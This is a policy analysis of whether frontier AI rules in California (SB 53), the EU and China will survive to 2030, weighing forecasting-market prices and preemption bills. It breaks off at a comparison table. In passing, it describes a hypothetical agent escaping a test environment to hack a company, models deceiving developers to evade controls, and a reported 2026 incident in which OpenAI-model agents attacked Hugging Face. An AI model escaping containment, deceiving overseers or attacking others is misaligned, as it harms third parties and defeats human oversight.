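# Will frontier AI rules in the US, EU and China survive to 2030? Forecasts and scenarios

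## What the three sets of rules require and what counts as survival

Frontier AI rules are laws and regulations that put duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. The United States, the European Union and China each have binding rules of this kind, though the American ones are state laws, not federal ones. The best known is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". China's regulations require companies to register algorithms and AI services with the state and to label what those services generate.

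These rules are all recent. The oldest of the Chinese rules took effect in March 2022 and SB 53 in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine a model provider before August 2026. The rules also may not be permanent. Members of Congress have introduced bills to override state AI laws, the EU has already amended the AI Act once, and Chinese regulators put the word "interim" in the title of one of their main texts. A forecast of whether the rules will last until 1 January 2030 depends on what they require companies to do and what counts as survival.

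### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

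SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, but SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model has to reach.

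A developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third parties took part. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious misconduct (such as a cyberattack) without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

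Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 defines a reportable "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the name suggests, so an alarming event in the news will not necessarily lead to enforcement under the law. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company, injuring nobody and causing well under a billion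 dollars in damage. On a literal reading, the developer has to report this only if the agent deceived it to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent them from reporting a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or retaliate against them for doing so. Large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

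The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The statute is aimed at this sort of broken promise, but the claim is only an allegation until the Attorney General takes it up.

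### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the law.

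The EU's concept of systemic risk is also broader than California's concept of catastrophic risk. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines it to include large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. After that, Article 55 adds four duties, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026:

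- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

These are in addition to the duties for every general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two, but the European Commission's *Article 53* excludes systemic-risk models from this exemption.

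The Act leaves the question of how much testing is enough mostly to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with a Safety and Security chapter for this class of models. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A company that doesn't sign still has the same four duties and must convince the Commission that it meets them some other way. The Code could therefore fall out of use while the duties stay in force, so the two need separate forecasts.

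The AI Office, which is legally part of the Commission, supervises compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can be fined for breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, or refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

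According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the fines on 2 August 2026, while models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates. Every transition period for these models will therefore end well before 2030.

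### China's filing and labelling rules

China's rules start from a different worry. None of them has a compute threshold, and their subject is mostly what the public sees.

Filing began with the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022. They apply to algorithms that choose, rank or generate what users see. Under Article 24, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching. The provider gives its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report. The quoted phrase comes from earlier Chinese internet regulation and covers forums, short video, chat groups and anything else that gives people a channel to express opinions or the means to organise.

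The Provisions on Deep Synthesis, in force since 10 January 2023, extended the filing duty to services that generate or alter text, images, audio and video, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, requires generative services with the same public-opinion attributes to complete a security assessment as well as a filing. In practice this works much like a licence, because the developer submits its assessment and test results and the service opens to the public after the regulator accepts them. The Measures do not cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, whereas SB 53 specifically covers internal use.

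The newest rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible mark on several kinds of generated content. They must also put a hidden mark in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and shows that the content is synthetic. Platforms must check for this metadata and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A user may ask for a copy without the visible mark after accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

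China's fines are far smaller than Europe's. Under the 2022 Provisions, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Losing the service is the greater threat. The 2022 Provisions let the authorities stop a provider from updating its information, and the 2023 Interim Measures let them suspend the service. The labelling measures set no fines of their own and refer violations to other laws.

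These rules target content and public opinion far more than catastrophic risk. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that set out the criteria for the security assessment, listed 31 kinds of risk. The first group was content that violates "core socialist values", and discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of personal rights made up most of the rest. The document included advice to developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but no test for these abilities. A Chinese model could therefore pass every step of the filing process without anyone checking whether it can escape its developer's control.

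China's filing and labelling rules can be compared with SB 53 and Article 55 because they are legally binding. Chinese bodies have published documents that deal with loss of control and weapons, notably the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its 2025 revision, but these are guidance that companies can legally ignore. Filing and labelling are the steps a leading Chinese developer must take before and after it releases a model to the domestic public. They also give the state an existing means of control that it could later use for other risks. Their survival would show that China still regulates its most capable public models, but would be very little evidence of whether it guards against catastrophe.

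| | SB 53 (California) | Systemic-risk duties (EU) | Filing and labelling (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people (filing); generative services and content platforms (labelling) |
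| Main duties | Safety framework, pre-release report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Algorithm filing, security assessment for generative services, visible and metadata labels |
| Who enforces | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | European Commission, through the AI Office | CAC, with the police, telecoms and other authorities |
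| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines up to 100,000 yuan under the 2022 rules; suspension of services; penalties under other laws |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | 1 March 2022, 10 January 2023, 15 August 2023 and 1 September 2025 |

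### Four outcomes on 1 January 2030

"Will the rule survive?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but at least four different situations could hold on the day:

- The rule is in force and enforced.
- The rule is in force but unenforced: companies are still legally bound, and the authority has taken no formal action against any of them recently.
- The rule has been carried over into a replacement. The old text no longer binds anyone, but a new one places its main duties on the same kind of company.
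- The rule is gone or suspended, with nothing equivalent in its place. This includes repeal, a court order blocking it, and a postponement that runs past the date.

Only the first outcome is survival in the full sense, and the choice of definition can greatly change a forecast. If the four outcomes had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in that order (figures chosen only for illustration), the same forecaster could give the rule a 40% chance of being in force and enforced, a 70% chance of being in force, and a 90% chance of being in force or carried over. Two people quoting 40% and 90% might therefore differ only in how they define survival.

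Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (displaces) it. If Congress preempted it without a replacement, SB 53 would count as "gone" even though its text remained in the state code. If the federal law required published frameworks and incident reports and penalized noncompliance, SB 53 would count as "carried over". A federal law that kept only the whistleblower protection would not be enough to count as "carried over".

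SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then follow the federal rule instead. The law would still be in force, because California could withdraw the option and a breach of the federal standard would be a breach of SB 53.

If California or Brussels raises a compute threshold, the rule still counts as surviving as long as it covers some developers. If a court strikes out part of SB 53, the Act's severability clause keeps the rest in force, and the law counts as surviving if its main duties are in the part that remains. In China, a permanent regulation that takes over the filing duty from the Interim Measures would count as a carry-over. China's two duties, filing and labelling, are spread over four texts, so it is better to forecast them separately and count the set as surviving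 only if both do.

### A working test of "enforced"

None of the laws defines how much activity makes a rule "enforced", so a forecaster has to choose a test. A reasonable one is whether, within the previous two years, the responsible authority has taken formal action under the rule against a covered developer or provider. For 1 January 2030, that means between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2029.

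In California, a lawsuit, settlement or subpoena counts if it is based on SB 53. In the EU, a request for information under the AI Act is enough, because a provider that ignores one can be fined and a full case could easily take longer than two years. In China, only a warning, correction order, fine, refusal or suspension directed at a provider over filing or labelling counts. The CAC's lists of accepted filings do not count, because they show that the procedure is running, not that the CAC has acted against anyone who skipped it. Penalties for users who post unlabelled videos do not count either. A new step in an old case, such as a judgment or a fine, counts, but a pending case with no new step does not.

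The test could wrongly classify a law as unenforced, because a law that every company obeys might produce no formal acts. It would also miss secret requests for information. The alternative is to judge how seriously companies take the rules, but two careful people could resolve that question differently from the same evidence.

California's case against OpenAI shows how much depends on the wording. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, asking a judge to order OpenAI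 to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

California clearly enforced SB 53 in 2026 if enforcement means any formal safety action against a covered developer. If enforcement requires a penalty or judgment under SB 53, filing a lawsuit is not enough.

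Whether the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* passes the working test depends on its legal grounds. Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The words "civil penalties" in the title don't settle whether the suit relies on SB 53, because the unfair-competition law has penalties of its own. However, that law also bans "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs use a breach of another statute to prove one. The suit passes if its detailed claims use SB 53 in that way. It fails if they rest only on nuisance and deception, even though the defendant, prosecutor and subject are exactly those SB 53 was meant to cover.

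Even if the suit rests on SB 53, a complaint from November 2026 falls outside the 2028–2029 window. It would count toward the 2030 forecast only if it led to something within that window, such as a ruling or settlement on SB 53 grounds in 2028.

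## What published forecasts say

Forecasting websites have published probabilities for several events that could end, weaken or test these rules. None of these forecasts gives the probability that SB 53, the EU's systemic-risk duties or China's filing and labelling rules will be in force and enforced on 1 January 2030. The closest ones cover narrower events, mostly with earlier deadlines.

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets where people trade for real money. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and people conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, as HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) explains. Manifold is similar but uses play money called mana. On Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, participants instead enter probabilities, which each site combines into a crowd forecast.

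### Preemption by Congress

Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* (2025) is the question that bears most directly on whether the Californian law survives. It stood at 50% on 19 April 2026, but only one person had traded on it, for a total of 50 mana. That trader bet 20 mana on "no" because the AI-generated description gave the wrong deadline, then sold after the question's creator admitted the mistake. Manifold questions usually open at 50%, so the figure is probably just the starting price and should be ignored.

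The resolution criteria are more useful than the price. The answer is "yes" if a federal statute on AI safety, transparency or incident reporting is in effect and displaces major provisions of SB 53. Executive orders, agency rules and court decisions don't count, and neither do funding conditions without express preemption. If California repeals or materially alters SB 53 before a federal law displaces it, the answer is "no". Some examples show how far this is from asking whether SB 53 survives:

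- Congress replaces SB 53 with a federal law that has the same main duties. The answer is "yes", although the duties have carried over.
- A federal court strikes down the whole of SB 53. The answer is "no", although the law is gone.
- California makes a major amendment in 2027 and Congress preempts the amended law in 2028. The answer is "no", because the amendment came first.
- Congress bars states from regulating AI and sets no federal rules of its own. The answer is unclear, because this statute would displace SB 53 without regulating safety, transparency or incident reporting itself.

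A broader question on Manifold, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, has had slightly more trading. It stood at 24% on 24 March 2026, with 13 traders and about 2,300 mana traded, down from 38% with 6 traders on 24 November 2025. The deadline is the end of the current Congress.

Here a "yes" requires much less. A law that penalises states for regulating AI is enough, and so is one that displaces only some kinds of AI rule. The question's author gives the example of a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, which would stop states from enforcing their laws against developers, but only in narrow circumstances. SB 53 could therefore remain almost unchanged even if the question resolves "yes". It could also lose force if the question resolves "no", because the criteria exclude implicit preemption, where a federal law without a preemption clause overrides state rules that contradict it.

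Of these questions, only Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation be in* has a 2030 deadline. It stood at 34% on 16 December 2025, with 5 traders. To resolve "yes", the moratorium must cover most state regulation of AI, including rules on catastrophic risk, so it would almost certainly cover SB 53. However, it only has to be in place "at any point before 2030", so a moratorium that began in 2027 and expired in 2029 would resolve the question "yes" and leave SB 53 in force on 1 January 2030.

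A condition attached to more than $10 billion in federal funding for a majority of states would count as a moratorium even without a ban, and California could turn down the money and keep its law. The author has said that a court ruling against state AI regulation in general, or systematic funding cuts by the executive branch, could also count. For these reasons, 34% is not an estimate of the chance that SB 53 will be gone by 2030.

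### Court orders

The most pessimistic figure for SB 53 comes from Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). On 13 February 2026, the crowd gave a 72.4% chance that a court would stop California from enforcing some part of the law by the deadline, up 13 points in a month. The site opened the question two weeks after President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.

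This is also a low bar. A temporary restraining order, a declaratory judgment against a single provision, or a settlement that prevents enforcement all count if the relief takes effect. An order suspending one reporting duty for two weeks would be enough, even though SB 53 would survive it.

Some evidence suggests that no court had blocked all of SB 53 by the deadline. 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията* reports that nonprofits that sued five AI companies on 12 November 2026 still accused them of violating the law. This is consistent with a "no" but doesn't prove one, because a court could have blocked a minor provision and the nonprofits could still have relied on the rest.

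New York has a comparable law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Good Judgment Open's *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025) applied the same criteria to it, and the forecast stood at 50% when the question launched in December 2025.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls the prediction partially resolved. Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025, but it directs the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court and cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Under criteria the report set in advance, the prediction needs a Supreme Court ruling to count as fully correct. Lower-court injunctions would support counting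 it as partly correct, and it fails if the lawsuits succeed or don't reach the Court in time.

Manifold's *SOAI#10* market put this prediction at 82% on 18 April 2026, with 34 traders. The market resolves according to how the State of AI Report grades itself in its 2026 edition, so the 82% is not the probability that Trump will lose in court, even though the market's title refers to an unconstitutional executive order. One trader who bought "yes" at 81% called the order's unconstitutionality debatable but expected a favourable grade anyway.

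### New federal safety rules

A federal safety law could replace SB 53's duties, or Congress could offer one in return for preemption. Forecasts of such a law are therefore relevant to whether SB 53's duties would carry over into federal law or be lost.

Metaculus has the largest crowd on this subject. Its question is whether a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models will come into being before 20 January 2029, the end of the current presidential term. Metaculus showed 35% with 104 forecasters in September 2025, in a list beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). By October it showed 25% with 114 forecasters, beside a question from Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023), *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*

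Two Manifold markets cover only 2026. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* stood at 26% on 9 May 2026 with 34 traders, and a second market on the same question stood at 37% on 8 January with 3 traders. A "yes" requires a statute or executive order that puts at least one new safety requirement on a private AI company, such as risk assessments, incident reporting or safety evaluations. The requirement must depend on the model's general capability, not on a particular use.

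For Polymarket's question on the same year, a bill counts only if it forbids the creation or release of certain AI systems, restricts training or use, or requires human oversight. These rules appear in *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027* and, for the previous year's version, in Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*. A federal copy of SB 53, with published frameworks and incident reports but no limits on models or their use, would probably resolve this question "no", but it would resolve the Manifold question "yes". Executive orders count only on Manifold.

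The Polymarket price was about 28% in mid-May 2026 and had fallen to 9% by 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*

### Enforcement in the EU

On 9 May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* put the chance of one by the end of the year at 63%. The market had 11 traders and 227 mana traded. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally until 2 August. Traders were therefore mostly betting on the last five months of the year.

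The question counts any publicly announced formal action against a provider of a systemic-risk model. Even a request for information qualifies, as does an investigation, a notice of non-compliance, a binding order or a fine. The 63% is therefore mainly a forecast that the Commission will take and announce a first formal step. The chance of a fine in 2026 must be lower, probably much lower, because a fine takes several more steps.

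The action can also be under any part of the AI Act, not just the systemic-risk duties, and can come from a national authority as well as the AI Office. If a national regulator opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over a banned use of AI, the answer would be "yes" even if the Commission had never used Article 55.

An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), gave a 35% chance that the Commission would use its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk by 31 December 2025. The 85 forecasters included bots, and the question was open for a single day. A "no" would be weak evidence about whether the duties work, because models above the compute threshold normally fall into the systemic-risk class without a designation.

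### The forecasts side by side

The table gives the number of forecasters where the site shows it.

| Event | Probability and date | Forecasters | Deadline | What is enough for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law preempts SB 53 (Manifold) | 50%, 19 April 2026 | 1 | November 2028 | A statute on AI safety, transparency or incident reporting that displaces major provisions |
| Federal law preempts state AI rules (Manifold) | 38%, 24 November 2025; 24%, 24 March 2026 | 6; 13 | 3 January 2027 | Express preemption of some AI rules, or penalties for states that regulate |
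| Moratorium on nearly all state AI rules (Manifold) | 34%, 16 December 2025 | 5 | Any time before 2030 | A ban, or a condition on more than $10 billion in funding; some court or executive action could count |
| Court blocks part of SB 53 (Good Judgment Open) | 72.4%, 13 February 2026 | – | 10 October 2026 | Any injunction, declaratory judgment or settlement that takes effect |
| Court blocks part of New York's RAISE Act (Good Judgment Open) | 50%, December 2025 | – | 14 November 2026 | The same |
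| Trump's order against state AI laws is unconstitutional (Manifold) | 82%, 18 April 2026 | 34 | 2026 edition of the State of AI Report | The report grades its own prediction as correct |
| US mandates safety checks on AI models (Metaculus) | 35%, September 2025; 25%, October 2025 | 104; 114 | 20 January 2029 | A law, regulation or executive order |
| US adds an AI safety requirement (Manifold, two markets) | 37%, 8 January 2026; 26%, 9 May 2026 | 3; 34 | 31 December 2026 | A statute or executive order with one requirement based on general capability |
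| US enacts an AI safety bill (Polymarket, from ClearMarket) | 9%, 3 June 2026 | – | 31 December 2026 | A statute that bans systems, limits training or use, or requires human oversight |
| EU takes enforcement action against a frontier lab (Manifold) | 63%, 9 May 2026 | 11 | 31 December 2026 | A public request for information or anything stronger |
| Commission designates a systemic-risk model (Metaculus) | 35%, 19 November 2025 | 85, including bots | 31 December 2025 | One designation |

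Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026. All the American figures predate that change, so they are best read as a record of what people thought at the time.

### What thin trading does to a price

A market price is informative when many people have had a reason to correct it. If a price is too high, someone who knows better can profit by betting against it, which pushes it down. In a market with very few traders, a wrong price may not have been corrected.

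On Manifold a price can exist without two people disagreeing, because an automated market maker takes the other side of each bet. In its simplest form it holds *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, and sets the probability of "yes" at *n* / (*y* + *n*). When someone bets *b* mana on "no", the market maker adds *b* shares of each kind to its holdings. It then hands over enough "no" shares to bring the product *y* × *n* back to its old value. If it started with *L* shares of each kind, and so at 50%, the new probability is:

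*L*² / (*L*² + (*L* + *b*)²)

The SB 53 question has a pool of about 1,000 mana. By this formula, a bet of 20 mana on "no" would move the price from 50% to 49%. A "no" bet of 1,000 mana, the amount Manifold offers new users for signing up, would move it from 50% to 20%. One new user who knows nothing about Congress could therefore produce what looks like a confident forecast. The EU enforcement question has a pool of only 100 mana, so a bet of 20 mana on "yes" would move its price from 50% to 59%.

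Real-money markets can be thinly traded too. Polymarket's question on a US safety bill fell 7 points in one day in May 2026 on $151.51 of trading, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Orrery also recorded that on 18 May the price was 30 cents, with no trades in the previous 24 hours and about $1,900 available to trade against. The market's total volume since opening had reached $99,000 by early June, but total volume builds up over months and is a poor measure of how much money supports the current price.

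Some of the traders are programs. On Manifold's question about a US safety requirement, a bot bet on "no" when it put the chance at 12%. Seven weeks later it queried a Google language model, got an estimate of 45%, and switched its 20 mana to "yes". The bot cited news that the White House was studying a vetting system for new models, so the change had some basis. But a reader who checks a chatbot's probability against this market is partly comparing one model's guess with another's.

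Thin trading doesn't push prices in a known direction, so there is no standard correction for it. It makes sense to rely less on the price and more on other evidence. Prices are even less reliable in markets with a 2028 or 2030 deadline, because a trader who spots a mistake has to tie up money for years to profit from it.

Heavier trading helps but doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group, compared the results of 645 primary elections with Kalshi's odds the day before each one. HR NEWS reports that in the competitive races, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied. If that pattern held for a candidate priced at 20%, the true chance of winning would be about 26%. This is a single analysis, and elections are easier to trade than the survival of a regulation.

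### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Brier score is a common way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On this measure, the best-known forecasts about AI law did very well. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* ended with a crowd forecast of 1% for a binding federal AI law before 1 January 2026. Congress passed no law that met the criteria, so the forecast scored 0.0001. Beck and colleagues' Metaculus question on whether the EU AI Act would regulate foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) ended at 99% with 92 forecasters. It resolved "yes" in July 2024, so that forecast also scored 0.0001.

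Both questions were easy to forecast by the end. The EU adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, weeks before the Metaculus question resolved, and the RAND figure is the last one before the question closed. Metaculus' question on whether the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, would include a long moratorium on state AI laws is a more extreme case. Its forecast of 0.1%, from 19 forecasters in September 2025, came two months after Trump signed the law without the moratorium. Figures like these show that crowds notice what has already happened, but not that they can forecast three years ahead.

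Forecasts of dates during the EU's legislative process were also good. In Schoenegger (2021), *Passing of the AI Act*, the Metaculus crowd predicted that the Act would pass on 30 May 2024, nine days after it did. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), 40 forecasters ended at a 16% chance that the Act would be published in the EU's Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The question resolved "no", for a score of 0.03. The EU had passed the Act four days before that deadline but hadn't yet published it, so a question about passage by the same deadline would have resolved "yes".

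The record is weaker where a single official had a real choice. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) showed a 58.8% chance of the Act becoming law before 7 February 2026, after a jump of 28 points in one day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The 58.8% would score 0.17, though it was recorded while the question was still open and is not the crowd's final forecast. If the question on court orders against SB 53 resolved "no", its February figure of 72.4% would score 0.52, twice as bad as answering 50%.

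On federal legislation, betting that Congress would do nothing paid off throughout 2025. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* drew 61 traders and 120,000 mana, against one trader and 50 mana for the SB 53 question, and resolved "no". Polymarket's question on a US safety bill in 2025 had 499 traders, by Struct's count, and Orrery lists it as settled at "no". People also traded $60,589 on a similar question, Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*

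These results support a low starting probability for major federal AI legislation in any given year. However, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, because the same inaction by one Congress decided them all. They also provide no evidence about enforcement, because none of the resolved questions was about whether a regulator would use an existing power.

### Missing forecasts for EU repeal and for China

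None of these forecasts gives the chance that the EU will repeal its systemic-risk duties by 2030 or covers China's filing or labelling rules, and none comes from a panel of selected experts. Such forecasts may exist elsewhere, but the figures above can't replace them. The 63% for EU enforcement is not the chance that the EU's rules will last, because a regulator can send a request for information this year under a law that the legislature repeals in 2028.

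People tend to write forecasting questions about events with a date and a public dispute, such as a vote in Congress, so the lack of crowd forecasts for the EU duties and the Chinese rules doesn't mean that those rules are safe. If China quietly replaces one regulation with another, there may be no date or public dispute until the CAC publishes a draft. Forecasters have to start from base rates and from how the authorities could change the law, and they have no crowd figure to compare their estimates with. Anyone who quotes a precise probability for the EU duties or the Chinese rules should be able to explain how they reached it.

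Questions that would fill the gap are easy to write. One for the EU could be "On 1 January 2030, will EU law require at least one provider of a general-purpose AI model to assess and mitigate systemic risks?" One for China could be "On 1 January 2030, will a national regulation require providers of public generative AI services to file with the CAC or its successor?" Both would count a replacement law as survival. Enforcement would need a separate question.

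## Whether Congress will override SB 53

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress could end SB 53 with a single clause. Republicans have tried to pass one several times since mid-2025, but none has become law. The later proposals would displace state rules but add much more federal regulation than the earlier ones, so if one of them passes, SB 53's duties are more likely to be carried over into federal law than to disappear.

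### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress first tried to override state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A budget bill of that kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium failed because the majority party abandoned it, not because of a filibuster. The margin probably overstates opposition to preemption in general, since this version would have replaced state rules with almost no federal ones.

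Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were promoting new language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws. They tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every December, but the final text left preemption out. In March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders planned a third try in a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

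That same month the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes it as a four-page document that imposes no obligations and preempts nothing by itself. A long draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office also appeared in March. Its preemption provision is in Section 1701, after titles on subjects such as copyright and government use of AI.

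On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan text, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called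 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then cut the draft down to its frontier-safety parts and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action since the House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced. The bill will die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

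### How the FRONTIER Act compares with SB 53

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, and goes further on most points. This table uses the July text.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
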